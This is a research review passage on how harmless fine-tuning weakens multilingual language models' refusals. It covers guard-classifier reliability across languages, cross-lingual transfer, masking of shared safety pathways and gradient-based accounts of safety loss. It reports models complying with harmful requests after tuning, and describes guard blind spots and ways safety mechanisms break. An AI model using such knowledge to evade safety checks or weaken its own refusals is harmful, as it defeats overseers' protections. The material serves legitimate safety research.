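Four readers saw Korean answers from the untuned and tuned models without being told which model wrote each one. One reader was an author of the study, and the other three were native speakers from outside the team. The table shows how many answers each reader marked unsafe before and after fine-tuning, next to the guard's count for the same prompts. Granite 4.1, an IBM model with about 3 billion weights, was a second test case.

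| Reader | Model | Prompts | Reader, before and after | Guard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (author), first sheet | Tiny Aya | 94 | 1, 5 | 2, 11 |
| 1 (author), second sheet | Tiny Aya | 145 | 5, 11 | 6, 18 |
| 2 | Tiny Aya | 225 | 11, 28 | 13, 54 |
| 3 | Tiny Aya | 150 | 26, 52 | 12, 53 |
| 4 | Tiny Aya | 150 | 12, 39 | 12, 53 |
| 1 (author) | Granite | 150 | 83, 84 | 31, 66 |
| 2 | Granite | 75 | 9, 14 | 12, 30 |
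| 3 | Granite | 50 | 9, 20 | 9, 23 |
| 4 | Granite | 49 | 7, 15 | 8, 22 |

The three outside readers all found a clear rise on Tiny Aya. Their sheets included, by design, all 53 prompts on which the guard's verdict had changed, so the raw counts exaggerate the rise. After reweighting to represent all 291 prompts, the team estimated rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, which are roughly 40% to 75% of the 14.1 points the guard measured at that seed.

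Neither of the author's two Tiny Aya sheets showed a statistically significant rise (p = 0.22 and 0.07). Across both sheets, which covered different prompts, unsafe answers rose from 6 to 16. This rise of 10 is about half the 21 the guard counted, a share roughly in line with the outside readers' results. The author probably read too few answers to detect the rise.

The guard's mistakes before and after fine-tuning don't seem to cancel out in the comparison. On the author's first sheet, which used random prompts, the guard flagged 1 of the 97 untuned answers and 6 of the 89 tuned answers that the author considered safe. It also missed more harm before tuning than after. Of the answers Reader 3 marked unsafe, it flagged 9 of 26 before tuning and 45 of 52 after. The choice of prompts exaggerates this second difference, but both kinds of error make the measured rise too large.

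The readings also have weaknesses. Readers 3 and 4 agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.59), and the team hadn't registered their sheet in advance. Reader 2's marks came back as a pasted list, which the registered rules had excluded. Tuned answers were also shorter, so a reader might have guessed which model wrote them. But readers 3 and 4 also read answers to 40 English prompts, and there they marked slightly fewer answers unsafe after tuning than before. Reader 3's count fell from 10 to 7 and reader 4's from 7 to 5, so they evidently weren't just marking down every answer that looked fine-tuned.

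### Flags on harmless requests

A guard that responds only to harm should flag few answers to harmless requests, before or after fine-tuning. Nikkumbh and colleagues tested this with 250 safe prompts per language from XSTest, whose questions sound dangerous but aren't. In Korean, the share of answers flagged rose from 5.6% to 11.1% after fine-tuning.

If this entire increase is a false reaction to the style of the tuned answers, and the same reaction affects harmful requests, subtracting it leaves a Korean rise of 7.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 12.4), or 57% of the original. That falls within the readers' range, but the match may be partly luck, because some of the increase may be real. A model that refuses less will answer more questions that sound dangerous, and some of those answers, which nobody has read, may really be bad.

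The same subtraction would eliminate the rise in Chinese, because flags increased more on harmless requests than on harmful ones. No one has done a blinded reading in Chinese, so it isn't clear that the model became less safe in that language.

Another guard, Llama Guard, also seems to react to style. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a safety method that moved a model's answers away from flat refusals and towards discussing the topic. Llama Guard then flagged more answers, and the paper suggests that it was reacting to the change in style even where the content was harmless. Llama Guard also made the opposite error, passing an answer that the researchers considered harmful.

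### A less certain result on Granite

On Granite, the guard measured a larger rise in Korean, from 19.2% to 40.3%, and again detected no change in English. But its flag rate on harmless Korean requests also rose, by 13.1 points, which would account for more than half of the increase.

Readers 3 and 4 found a significant rise in unsafe answers, reader 2 found a smaller one that could be chance, and the author found none. The author's standard was far stricter. Of the 100 Granite answers that all four read, the author marked 57 unsafe, and the others each marked between 20 and 29. Under the author's standard, an answer that goes from vaguely improper to plainly dangerous counts as unsafe both times, so it seems reasonable to give the author's reading less weight. However, readers 3 and 4 saw only 50 prompts. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the Granite rise likely but not established.

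### Guards in other languages

In other comparisons, agreement between guards and people varies widely by language. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, compared Qwen3Guard's verdicts with human labels on 50 prompts per language and found 100% agreement in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. The annotators read everything in Korean translation, so translation errors may have lowered agreement in the other three languages. The perfect Korean score, compared with the 24 out of 30 that Nikkumbh and colleagues found, also shows how much results from such small samples can vary.

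The amount of text in a language doesn't fully predict how well a language model can judge answers in it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by government AI safety bodies, compared a model acting as judge with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, so this judge tended to understate harm.

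Human reviewers were also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly on several answers, and a reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second look. The Korean team recommended replacing the choice between acceptable and unacceptable with a graded scale. Borderline answers were also a problem in South Asian languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) found a kappa of 0.63 between GPT-4o and human annotators, and many of the disagreements involved answers that either GPT-4o or the annotators had called ambiguous.

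*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, reported a more encouraging result. Qwen's guard agreed with people on about 93% of answers across ten languages. However, percent agreement can make a guard look more accurate than it is. If people judge 90% of answers safe, a guard that labels everything safe agrees with them 90% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

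Researchers who fine-tune a model mainly need a guard to measure the change in the unsafe rate correctly, rather than the rate itself. Shin and Hwang scored the same answers with two guards. In Swahili, a guard based on Google's Gemma rated 55.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe, while Qwen3Guard rated only 14.7% unsafe. After fine-tuning on Swahili, both rates rose by about 3 points. In Telugu, the guards disagreed on the direction of the change, with one rate rising by 1.9 points and the other falling by 1.0. In Korean, they agreed on both the unsafe rate and a rise of about 20 points after training on tens of thousands of Korean instructions. This agreement makes a real rise in Korean more believable, though the result comes from a different model and much more data.

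Few studies use a second guard. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used language models as judges in several languages or in low-resource languages, and found that they commonly relied on a single judge.

### Confused answers

Some answers are neither refusals nor harmful help. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, volunteer researchers gave harmful requests to Tiny Aya Global, the model that Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned. The requests mixed English with another language, such as Hindi or Romanian. About 30% of the untuned model's answers were what the researchers call confused: it replied in the wrong language, translated the request instead of answering it, or produced nonsense. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, these answers would have counted as safe, and the model would have scored 96% safe even though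 it refused only 66% of the requests.

Deng and colleagues rarely labeled answers invalid in their tests of large models. When they asked ChatGPT harmful questions plainly in Korean, 1.6% of its answers were invalid. The label seems to matter much more for smaller models and mixed-language requests.

Fine-tuning can also turn safe answers into invalid ones. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on another model's responses to harmful requests, hoping to make it refuse more often. Its rate of unsafe answers didn't change significantly, but its rate of safe answers fell because more of its answers were invalid.

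Qwen3Guard has no label for confusion, which makes the Swahili results of Nikkumbh and colleagues hard to interpret. Refusals fell by 9 points while flags barely changed, so the share of answers that were neither refused nor flagged rose from about 43% to 52%. Those answers could be harmless, confused, or harmful in ways the guard missed. The team translated the unflagged Swahili answers into English and ran the guard on the translations. With the new flags included, the flagged rate was 17.9% for the untuned model and 25% to 29% for the tuned ones. This suggests that the guard had missed some harm in Swahili, but nobody checked the translations, and rechecking only unflagged answers can only add flags.

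Judges may also be less reliable when fine-tuning has made a model less fluent. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) used two judges with a separate label for incoherent answers. The judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases for LoRA-tuned models and their untuned originals, but in 93.3% of cases for fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent.

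### Scores that change between runs

Even with a perfect guard, a model's score would vary somewhat from run to run. Fraser and colleagues gave each model the same 440 requests five times, with the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) at 0.7. The scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for untuned ones. When asked for abuse of Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user in one run and wrote the abuse in another.

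Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance in the Llama models but had no visible effect on Mistral. Even for Llama, the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who fine-tuned only one model could have concluded the opposite. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its compliance fell below the untuned model's. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures, which would hide the effect of the training.

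*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the same problem for individual requests. Across repeated runs, an average of 7.8% of requests switched between refusal and compliance at temperature 0, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each request only once misclassified 7.6% of requests.

Nikkumbh and colleagues always had the model choose its most probable next word, which removes most of this randomness but doesn't show what users would see at higher temperatures. Their intervals also cover only the choice of prompts, not the variation between seeds. A rise of 10 to 14 points in every seed is too consistent to dismiss as noise, but differences of two or three points might be noise. In one run, loading the untuned model in a compressed 4-bit format raised its English flagged rate by 5.5 points, more than fine-tuning did.

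### Lost refusals or general damage

Fine-tuning made Tiny Aya worse at following ordinary instructions, the task it was being trained on. Its average score fell from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. The extra unsafe answers could therefore be part of a general decline. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes left this unresolved, because the task score fell in every variant. Halving the training time produced the largest Korean rise, 21.0 points, and the lowest task score.

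Nikkumbh and colleagues next applied only a fraction of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. With a quarter of the change applied, the Korean flagged rate still rose by 4.0 points, and they detected no fall in the task score. This suggests safety can weaken before general ability does, but after they subtracted the guard's reaction to harmless requests, the remaining 3.2 points were not distinguishable from zero.

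They also replaced the trained change with random changes of the same size. The flagged rate hardly moved (+0.3 and −0.3 points), so the size of the change alone can't explain the rise. But the random changes didn't lower the task score either, so this test can't rule out general damage.

A more useful test was a fine-tune that succeeded at its task, writing one-sentence news summaries. The team trained the model on 400 examples in each of the three languages. Its score on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, rose 8.2 points from 31.2. The Korean flagged rate still rose 4.5 points, and this time flags on harmless Korean requests didn't increase. So refusals can weaken even when fine-tuning works. The test isn't perfect, because part of the gain came from learning to write shorter answers, the general task score still fell by 0.45, and nobody has read the flagged answers.

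The team also examined the model's internal representations to find out why its behavior changed more in Korean than in English. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in these representations. Fine-tuning moved the representations of Korean and English requests almost equally far along that direction, so the distance doesn't explain the difference between the languages.

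### Does mixing languages matter?

Poor Korean training data was an obvious possible cause, since 7 of 30 Korean rows had failed a quality check. Nikkumbh and colleagues therefore trained a version without Korean, adding English and Chinese rows to keep the total about the same. They also trained on one language at a time.

| Training languages | Rows | Rise in Korean flagged rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
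| English, Korean and Chinese | 1,800 | 12.7 |
| English and Chinese | 1,747 | 13.2 |
| English, Korean and Chinese | 519 | 12.6 |
| English | 600 | 8.0 |
| Korean | 600 | 11.2 |
| Chinese | 600 | 11.6 |

Removing the Korean rows made no detectable difference, so the rise doesn't require any Korean data. It doesn't require mixing languages either, since training on 600 English rows alone raised the Korean rate by 8 points. The English rate barely moved in that run, so a team that trained and tested only in English would have noticed almost no change.

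It is harder to tell whether mixing languages makes things worse, because the main run had three times as many rows as each single-language run as well as more languages. The 519-row mixture is a better comparison because it is close in size to the single-language sets. It raised the Korean rate by 4.6 points more than English alone (95% interval 1.4 to 7.8), but by only about a point more than Korean or Chinese alone. Including a language other than English may therefore matter more than the number of languages. These results are exploratory and depend on one guard and one model. A mixed set that repeats its instructions in three languages also contains fewer different instructions than a single-language set of the same size, which could affect the result.

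The effect of the main mixture also appeared in languages outside the training data. The guard measured rises of 11.7 points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese, but no person has checked its verdicts in these languages.

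## How training in one language changes answers in another

The guard flagged more of Tiny Aya's Korean answers even when the fine-tuning data contained no Korean. This is an example of cross-lingual transfer, in which training a model on data in one language changes its behaviour in another. Developers usually welcome transfer because it lets them train a model in a few languages and use it in many. But it can also weaken refusals in languages they neither trained on nor tested.

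### How an update crosses languages

A multilingual model uses the same weights for every language. Roughly, its lowest layers turn words into internal representations, its middle layers work with representations that languages largely share, and its highest layers turn the result back into words. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) relied on this division in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, where they taught chat models new languages by training only the two lowest and two highest layers, plus the parts that convert text into numbers and back.

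Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a Spanish request for a recipe. Some of the weights that change deal with Spanish grammar, but others help the model recognise a request for step-by-step instructions or set the length of its answer. The model uses many of the same weights to answer a Korean request for a recipe, so its Korean answer changes too.

A formula makes this more exact. Let g_A be the gradient of the training loss on an example in language A, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. One small training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_A. The loss on the same task in language B, where the gradient is g_B, then changes by about

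ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B is positive if training in A and training in B move the weights in broadly the same direction. Training in A then improves the model in B. If the two languages depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and training in A has almost no effect on the model in B.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. If r_B is the gradient of the loss on refusing a harmful request in language B, the step changes that loss by about −η (g_A · r_B). If the dot product is negative, the loss rises and the model becomes less likely to refuse, even though the training example was harmless and in another language. Because r_B differs between languages, one update can reduce refusals much more in Korean than in English. The approximation holds only for a single small step of the simplest training algorithm, but it explains how the same update can produce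 both useful transfer and lost refusals, in different amounts.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's representations of different languages more similar. *LuxInstruct* (2025) tuned models for Luxembourgish and measured how similar their representations of Luxembourgish became to those of English, French and German. Examples with an instruction in one of those three languages and an answer in Luxembourgish increased the similarity at least as much as examples entirely in Luxembourgish.

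### A few examples in a few languages

Because of transfer, a model can learn to follow instructions in many languages from very little multilingual data. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) started with PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They translated about 4,600 English instructions and answers into 11 other languages. To score a tuned model in a given language, they compared its answers with those of a model tuned only in that language. A larger version of PaLM 2 judged the answers, and a score of 50 meant the two models did equally well.

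Tuning a model in one language also helped in others. Hindi transferred worst on average, but the Hindi-tuned model still scored at least 30 in 9 of the 11 other languages. When Shaham and colleagues replaced 40 of the English examples with examples in the 11 other languages, fewer than four per language, scores in those languages rose substantially. When they repeated the experiment with only five languages besides English, scores also rose in six languages that were not in the tuning data. Dividing the same number of examples among more languages improved transfer up to about four languages, but beyond that it made little difference.

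A model trained on a mixture divided equally among 12 languages matched or beat the single-language models in 8 of those languages, with a twelfth as many examples in each. If only examples in the test language count, the mixture was at least 12 times as data-efficient in those eight. But every model trained on the same total number of examples, so the mixture's main advantage is that one model covers 12 languages.

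Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, 2023) found a similar pattern in models pretrained mostly on English, including Llama 2. They fine-tuned on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French. Adding Spanish alone made answers much more helpful in languages with a fair amount of pretraining text, and the gains levelled off at three languages. Answers were no better in languages included in the tuning data than in others. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which made up little of Llama 2's pretraining text, most answers remained nonsense.

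Part of the improvement came from answering in the right language. Kew and colleagues gave the lowest possible score to any answer in the wrong language, even a good English answer to a German question. Tasks with a more fixed format, such as choosing between given options, benefited less from multilingual tuning. Llama 2 therefore seems to have learned from the few hundred examples when to use abilities it already had. This can't be the whole explanation for PaLM 2, which answered in the user's language even after tuning in only one other language.

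Later work also attributes much of the transfer between languages to pretraining. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) used data in 11 languages to tune models that classify text rather than write it. The models scored 59.4 on average in those languages and 58.2 in others. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) also found strong transfer to languages missing from the tuning data, and attributes it to the variety of languages in the mixture. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Ji and Chen, who reported strong gains from including the test language in the tuning data. The paper also separates studies that replace English examples from studies that add other languages to a fixed English set. Adding languages also adds examples, so part of the gain may come from the extra data.

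It's hard to predict which languages will transfer well. Shaham and colleagues compared seven Slavic languages and found no strong link between transfer and a shared alphabet or mutual intelligibility. They also found that the amount of pretraining text in a language didn't significantly predict how well tuning in it transferred. Kew and colleagues found that too little pretraining text did limit transfer, but they included languages that were very rare in Llama 2's pretraining data. The 12 languages in Shaham and colleagues' main experiments were all among the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data. Perhaps transfer requires a certain amount of text in a language, and text beyond that makes less difference.

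Neither experiment tested how this data efficiency affects safety, because both started with models that had only been pretrained and so had no trained refusals to weaken. In a safety-trained model, fine-tuning on a mixture of languages might weaken refusals in more languages than fine-tuning on the same number of English examples. It might still weaken them less overall when the two approaches are compared at the same score.

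### Refusals in languages outside the training data

*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) found that harmful fine-tuning in one language can make a model unsafe in many others. Harmless data has a less regular effect. After Nikkumbh and colleagues tuned Tiny Aya, refusals fell by 9.3 points in Swahili and by an average of 4.9 points (95% interval 2.9 to 7.0) across six further languages outside the training data. However, estimated refusals rose slightly in Arabic and Bengali.

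The result also depended on the training data. With the smaller dataset, which people had written or edited, the estimated fall in Swahili was only 2.6 points, and its interval included zero. So a developer who sees no change in one untrained language can't assume that the others are safe, or that the next dataset will have the same effect.

Fine-tuning in another language can also weaken refusals in English. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an English request for a hidden place in London to commit a murder. Llama-3.2-1B refused this request before fine-tuning and in all three runs after fine-tuning in English. After fine-tuning on the same harmless examples in Chinese, it answered in all three runs. A few models also answered English requests in the language they had been fine-tuned in.

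### Shared safety pathways

If a model uses the same parts to refuse in different languages, damaging those parts should weaken refusals in all of them. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) looked for such parts among individual neurons and found that switching off the safety neurons a language shared with English made the model much less safe in that language. In August, *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to pathways, which are connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers.

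They looked for these pathways separately in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. For each neuron, they estimated how much it contributed to refusing 802 harmful requests and to answering 1,000 harmless ones. Neurons that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers counted as safety neurons. The researchers then linked two safety neurons in neighbouring layers if they were active together much more consistently on harmful requests, or if changing one had a clear effect on the other. The shared pathways for language B are those that also appear in English:

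P*_B = P_B ∩ P_English

To test whether the pathways matter, Miao and colleagues masked them while the model answered harmful requests. They replaced the activity of each pathway's neurons with its average on harmless requests, without changing the model's weights. As a control, they masked the same number of random pathways. The table shows the percentage of non-English harmful requests that led to an answer that GPT-4o judged unsafe. AdvBench-x is a multilingual version of a common set of harmful requests.

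| Model and test | No masking | All safety pathways masked | Same number of random pathways masked | Shared pathways masked | Same number of random pathways masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4 | 60.3 | 34.3 | 52.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5 | 82.7 | 32.7 | 91.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 61.2 | 41.2 | 53.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 77.4 | 45.1 | 79.0 | 44.1 |

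Masking the shared pathways raised the unsafe rate by 10 to 59 points, while masking random ones never changed it by more than 3. This is good evidence that refusals in other languages depend partly on components they share with English, because the researchers intervened in the model instead of only observing it. In languages that shared more pathways with English, the model was safer to begin with and lost more safety when those pathways were masked. Safety training also transferred to languages left out of the training data, where it reduced Gemma-2-9B's unsafe answers on MultiJail from 10.1% to 3.9% on average.

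In Qwen, masking only the shared pathways did more damage than masking all the safety pathways, which include the shared ones. This couldn't happen if every pathway simply added to the model's safety. Masking the larger set may have made some answers too poor to count as harmful, or some pathways may counteract others. Random pathways are a weak control, because many of them may do little in any task. Pathways that matter equally for some other skill would have been a stricter control.

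Small differences in the paper's results deserve little weight, because Gemma-2-9B's unsafe rate on the Bengali version of MultiJail before any training is 20.3% in one comparison and 13.0% in another. Most of the masking effects are far larger than that gap. The masking experiment shows what happens when the shared pathways stop working normally, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on harmless data affects them.

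### Why a shared mechanism can have uneven effects

Hawkins and colleagues found that tuning Llama-3.2-3B in any of the nine languages raised harmful compliance in English. When they tested each model in the language it was tuned in, compliance rose only in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, the four of the nine that Meta officially supports. These uneven results suggest that the languages do not all rely equally on one refusal mechanism, since damage to a mechanism they shared equally should affect them all in much the same way.

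Languages may depend on the shared mechanism to different degrees. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that refusal signals transfer well between languages in which a model has learned to refuse reliably, but that signals from Bashkir and Tajik were too weak to affect refusals in any language, including their own. Similarity between languages may also matter. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text and found that German safety neurons transferred better to French and Spanish than Chinese ones did.

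If languages lost different numbers of refusals only because they depend on the shared mechanism to different degrees, damage to that mechanism should reduce refusals most in the best-protected languages. This fits the Llama-3.2-3B results, assuming that Meta's safety training covered the officially supported languages best. It doesn't fit Tiny Aya, which refused most often in English but lost the fewest refusals there.

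The same change could also affect languages differently if requests in some of them start closer to the refusal boundary. For example, a model might refuse whenever an internal score is above zero, and a typical harmful request might score 3 in English and 1 in Korean. If an update lowered every score by 2, the model would still refuse the English request, which would score 1, but it would answer the Korean request, which would score −1.

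This would explain why Tiny Aya changed more in Korean than in English, even though requests in both languages moved about equally far along the refusal direction. It also roughly fits the drops in refusals across the four main test languages, which were smaller in English and Chinese, where the untuned model had refused most often, than in Korean and Swahili. But four languages are too few to establish a pattern, and a refusal rate doesn't show how close individual requests are to the boundary.

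A model also has to know a language well enough to give a harmful answer. This may partly explain why Tiny Aya's flagged rate in Swahili barely changed even though the model refused less often. The same drop in refusals could therefore lead to dangerous instructions in one language and nonsense in another.

These explanations concern the language of the test, but the language of the training data matters too. Two translations of an example can have the same meaning and still produce different gradients, because the model reads and predicts different words. In the formula above, a different g_A changes the effect on refusals in every other language. Even if the refusal mechanism is shared, this would explain why the same thousand examples affected English refusals differently depending on the language they were in.

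Researchers could test these ideas by fine-tuning a model on harmless data and then restoring only the weights on the shared pathways to their original values. If refusals returned in every language, the fine-tuning would probably have damaged the shared mechanism. If they returned only in some languages, damage elsewhere must be part of the cause. Researchers could also measure how close requests were to the refusal boundary before fine-tuning, to see whether that distance predicts the loss of refusals.

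### Adapting a model to a new language

The models discussed so far already had some ability in the languages of their fine-tuning data. When a model has little ability in a language, developers often use continued pretraining, which trains it to predict ordinary text in that language. This changes the model much more than fine-tuning on a thousand instructions would, and can make it lose other abilities.

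In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) taught Llama 2 Basque, Arabic and Indonesian, using training text that was either one-fifth English or had no English. They measured perplexity (lower is better) and accuracy on multiple-choice questions in the new language. They also tested whether the model could still pick up a pattern from a few examples. In one task, the prompt gives three lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and the model must give the largest number in a fourth list. The table shows the Basque results, with the question and pattern scores in per cent.

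| Model | Further training | Perplexity in Basque | Basque questions | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| | Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| | Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| | Basque, with English only in the first tenth | 3.08 | 35.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.18 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| | Basque and English | 1.73 | 55.8 | 42.0 |
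| | Basque only | 1.82 | 54.8 | 41.2 |

When trained without English in the mixture, Llama 2 learned to predict Basque text almost as well as with it, but it hardly improved on the questions and lost more than half of its ability to complete patterns. The pattern score dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly. After 100 steps, the weights had moved seven times as far from their starting point as with English included. Including English for the first tenth of training prevented most of the damage. In Llama 3.1, which already knew more Basque, leaving out English made little difference.

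Elhady and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on Basque alone with LoRA. The weights changed less than in full training with English, and the model kept most of its ability to complete patterns, but it barely improved on the Basque questions. The model may therefore have forgotten less with LoRA partly because it learned little Basque. Confirming this would require comparing the training methods at equal scores on the Basque questions.

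Their results show that an ability can disappear early in training while the model keeps getting better at predicting text in the new language. They don't show what happens to refusals, because the models had not gone through safety training. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), whose work Lemofouet and colleagues review, found that fine-tuning on new or artificial languages can make safety-trained models less safe even when the data are harmless.

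Yamaguchi and colleagues added new word fragments to the vocabularies of the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them on ordinary text in Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. Their method, ElChat, then blends the adapted weights with the original ones and restores the original weights for the markers that structure a conversation. They compared it with adaptation alone and with the chat vector method, which adapts a pretrained model and then adds the difference in weights between the original chat model and its pretrained version.

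Average safety scores in the seven languages mostly rose above those of the original chat models. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions. Llama 3.1's TruthfulQA score fell by 14 points after plain adaptation and by 11 with the chat vector, but rose by 1.4 with ElChat. The other two safety tests measure whether a model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones.

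These tests provide little evidence about refusals. A model that understands Tamil better may choose more true answers and recognise more hateful sentences, yet still explain how to make a weapon. ElChat also lowered the score on one test of following English instructions by 16 points. Models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse requests after pretraining, so such a large drop is a good reason to test refusals too.

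Tests of publicly available models had already provided a hint that adapting a model to a language could change its safety in either direction. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two versions that other developers had tuned to improve its Chinese or German. The models were given 2,400 prompts, and a classifier was used to detect hateful answers. It flagged 4.1% of answers from the original, 5.5% from the Chinese version and 4.0% from the German one, but neither difference from the original was statistically credible.

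On 1,000 prompts chosen for severe toxicity, the Chinese version gave hateful answers to 10.2% and the German version to 5.7%, compared with 7.2% for the original. On these prompts, both differences from the original were credible. The researchers didn't know exactly what data and methods the developers had used, so the results can't show that Chinese or German itself caused the change. Hateful language is also a narrower problem than complying with harmful requests. None of the community-tuned models the researchers examined came with published safety results, although people had downloaded the Chinese version more than 41,000 times in one month.

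## Why learning more from each example can weaken refusals

A method that learns more from each example because it changes the weights more will probably also weaken refusals more with each example. But a slower method needs more examples to learn the same task, so it may weaken refusals at least as much by the time it has learned it.

### Step size and the safety loss

A short calculation shows how the two comparisons can differ. The task loss measures how badly the model does on the fine-tuning data, and the safety loss is lower the more likely the model is to refuse harmful requests. Let g and s be the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss at the current weights. The matrix H describes the curvature of the safety loss, or how fast s changes as the weights move.

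A training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg. Putting this change into a second-order approximation of the safety loss gives

ΔL_safety ≈ −η(s · g) + ½η² gᵀHg

while the task loss falls by about η|g|². The first term is the one that can carry a change from one language to another. It is zero if the two gradients are perpendicular, or if safety training has brought the safety loss to a minimum, where s itself is zero. The second term remains. At a minimum it can't be negative, so a step either raises the safety loss or leaves it unchanged, and doubling the step quadruples the damage.

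Suppose that |g|² = 1, s · g = 0 and gᵀHg = 2, and that each step uses one example.

| Training | Examples | Fall in task loss | Rise in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One step of 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Four steps of 0.1 in the same direction | 4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The four small steps raise the safety loss by 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. The increases grow because each step starts farther from the point where s · g was zero. After one example each, the more efficient method, which takes the larger step, has lowered the task loss four times as much as the other method and raised the safety loss sixteen times as much. But once both methods have lowered the task loss by 0.4, both have raised the safety loss by 0.16.

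Hawkins and colleagues compared their two LoRA scaling ratios only after the same number of examples.

The two methods tie in the example only because they move in the same straight line. Data efficiency can also come from moving in a direction that improves the task just as much but along which the safety loss curves less. If gᵀHg were 0.5 in that direction, lowering the task loss by 0.4 would raise the safety loss by only 0.04.

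Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, so its direction contains random error, which does less damage when steps are small. Suppose a step of size η adds η² to the safety loss, on average, because of this error. One step of 0.4 then adds 0.16, but four steps of 0.1 add only 0.04, because independent errors partly cancel. Larger batches also reduce the error. A method that learns fast by taking large, noisy steps can therefore weaken safety more than a slower one, even for the same task gain.

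The safety loss also differs from the share of harmful requests a model answers. A refusal can become much less likely and still be the most likely response, so the share may stay flat at first as the loss rises, then jump. When Nikkumbh and colleagues applied a quarter of their weight change, the flagged rate in Korean rose about a third as much as it did with the full change. The curvature term alone would predict a sixteenth of the full change's rise in safety loss.

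### Why separate directions don't stay separate

In the example, the task gradient points partly in directions where the safety loss curves. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safer case, in which fine-tuning at first almost completely avoids those directions. This seems plausible in a large model. If a thousand directions out of a billion mattered for safety, a random update would put only about a millionth of its squared length into them.

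But training updates aren't random, and their direction changes as the model learns. Let t be the training time, meaning the step size multiplied by the number of steps, and let K be the curvature matrix of the task loss. For small steps, the weights have then moved by about

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Kg

Even if g does not point in the sensitive directions, Kg may. For example, a model might have two weights, x and y, with safety that depends only on y and a task loss of −x + xy. Both weights start at zero, where changing y has no effect on the task loss, so training at first changes only x. Once x is above zero, lowering y also reduces the task loss, so training starts to lower y too.

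The distance moved in sensitive directions then grows as t², and the safety loss, which depends on the square of that distance, grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16, compared with 4 in the earlier example. Springer and colleagues conclude that fragile safety is an intrinsic property of gradient descent and that better data can't fix it.

Their proof assumes that Kg points into the sensitive directions. They didn't measure whether it does, because the calculation takes too much compute for models of this size. The result also applies only to early training, when the task loss falls in proportion to t and the damage grows with t⁴, so the first steps bring most of the benefit with very little damage. The theorem therefore supports stopping early as much as it supports the view that the damage is inevitable.

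Their experiments don't show that damage is inevitable either. They fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, and Google's Gemini rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

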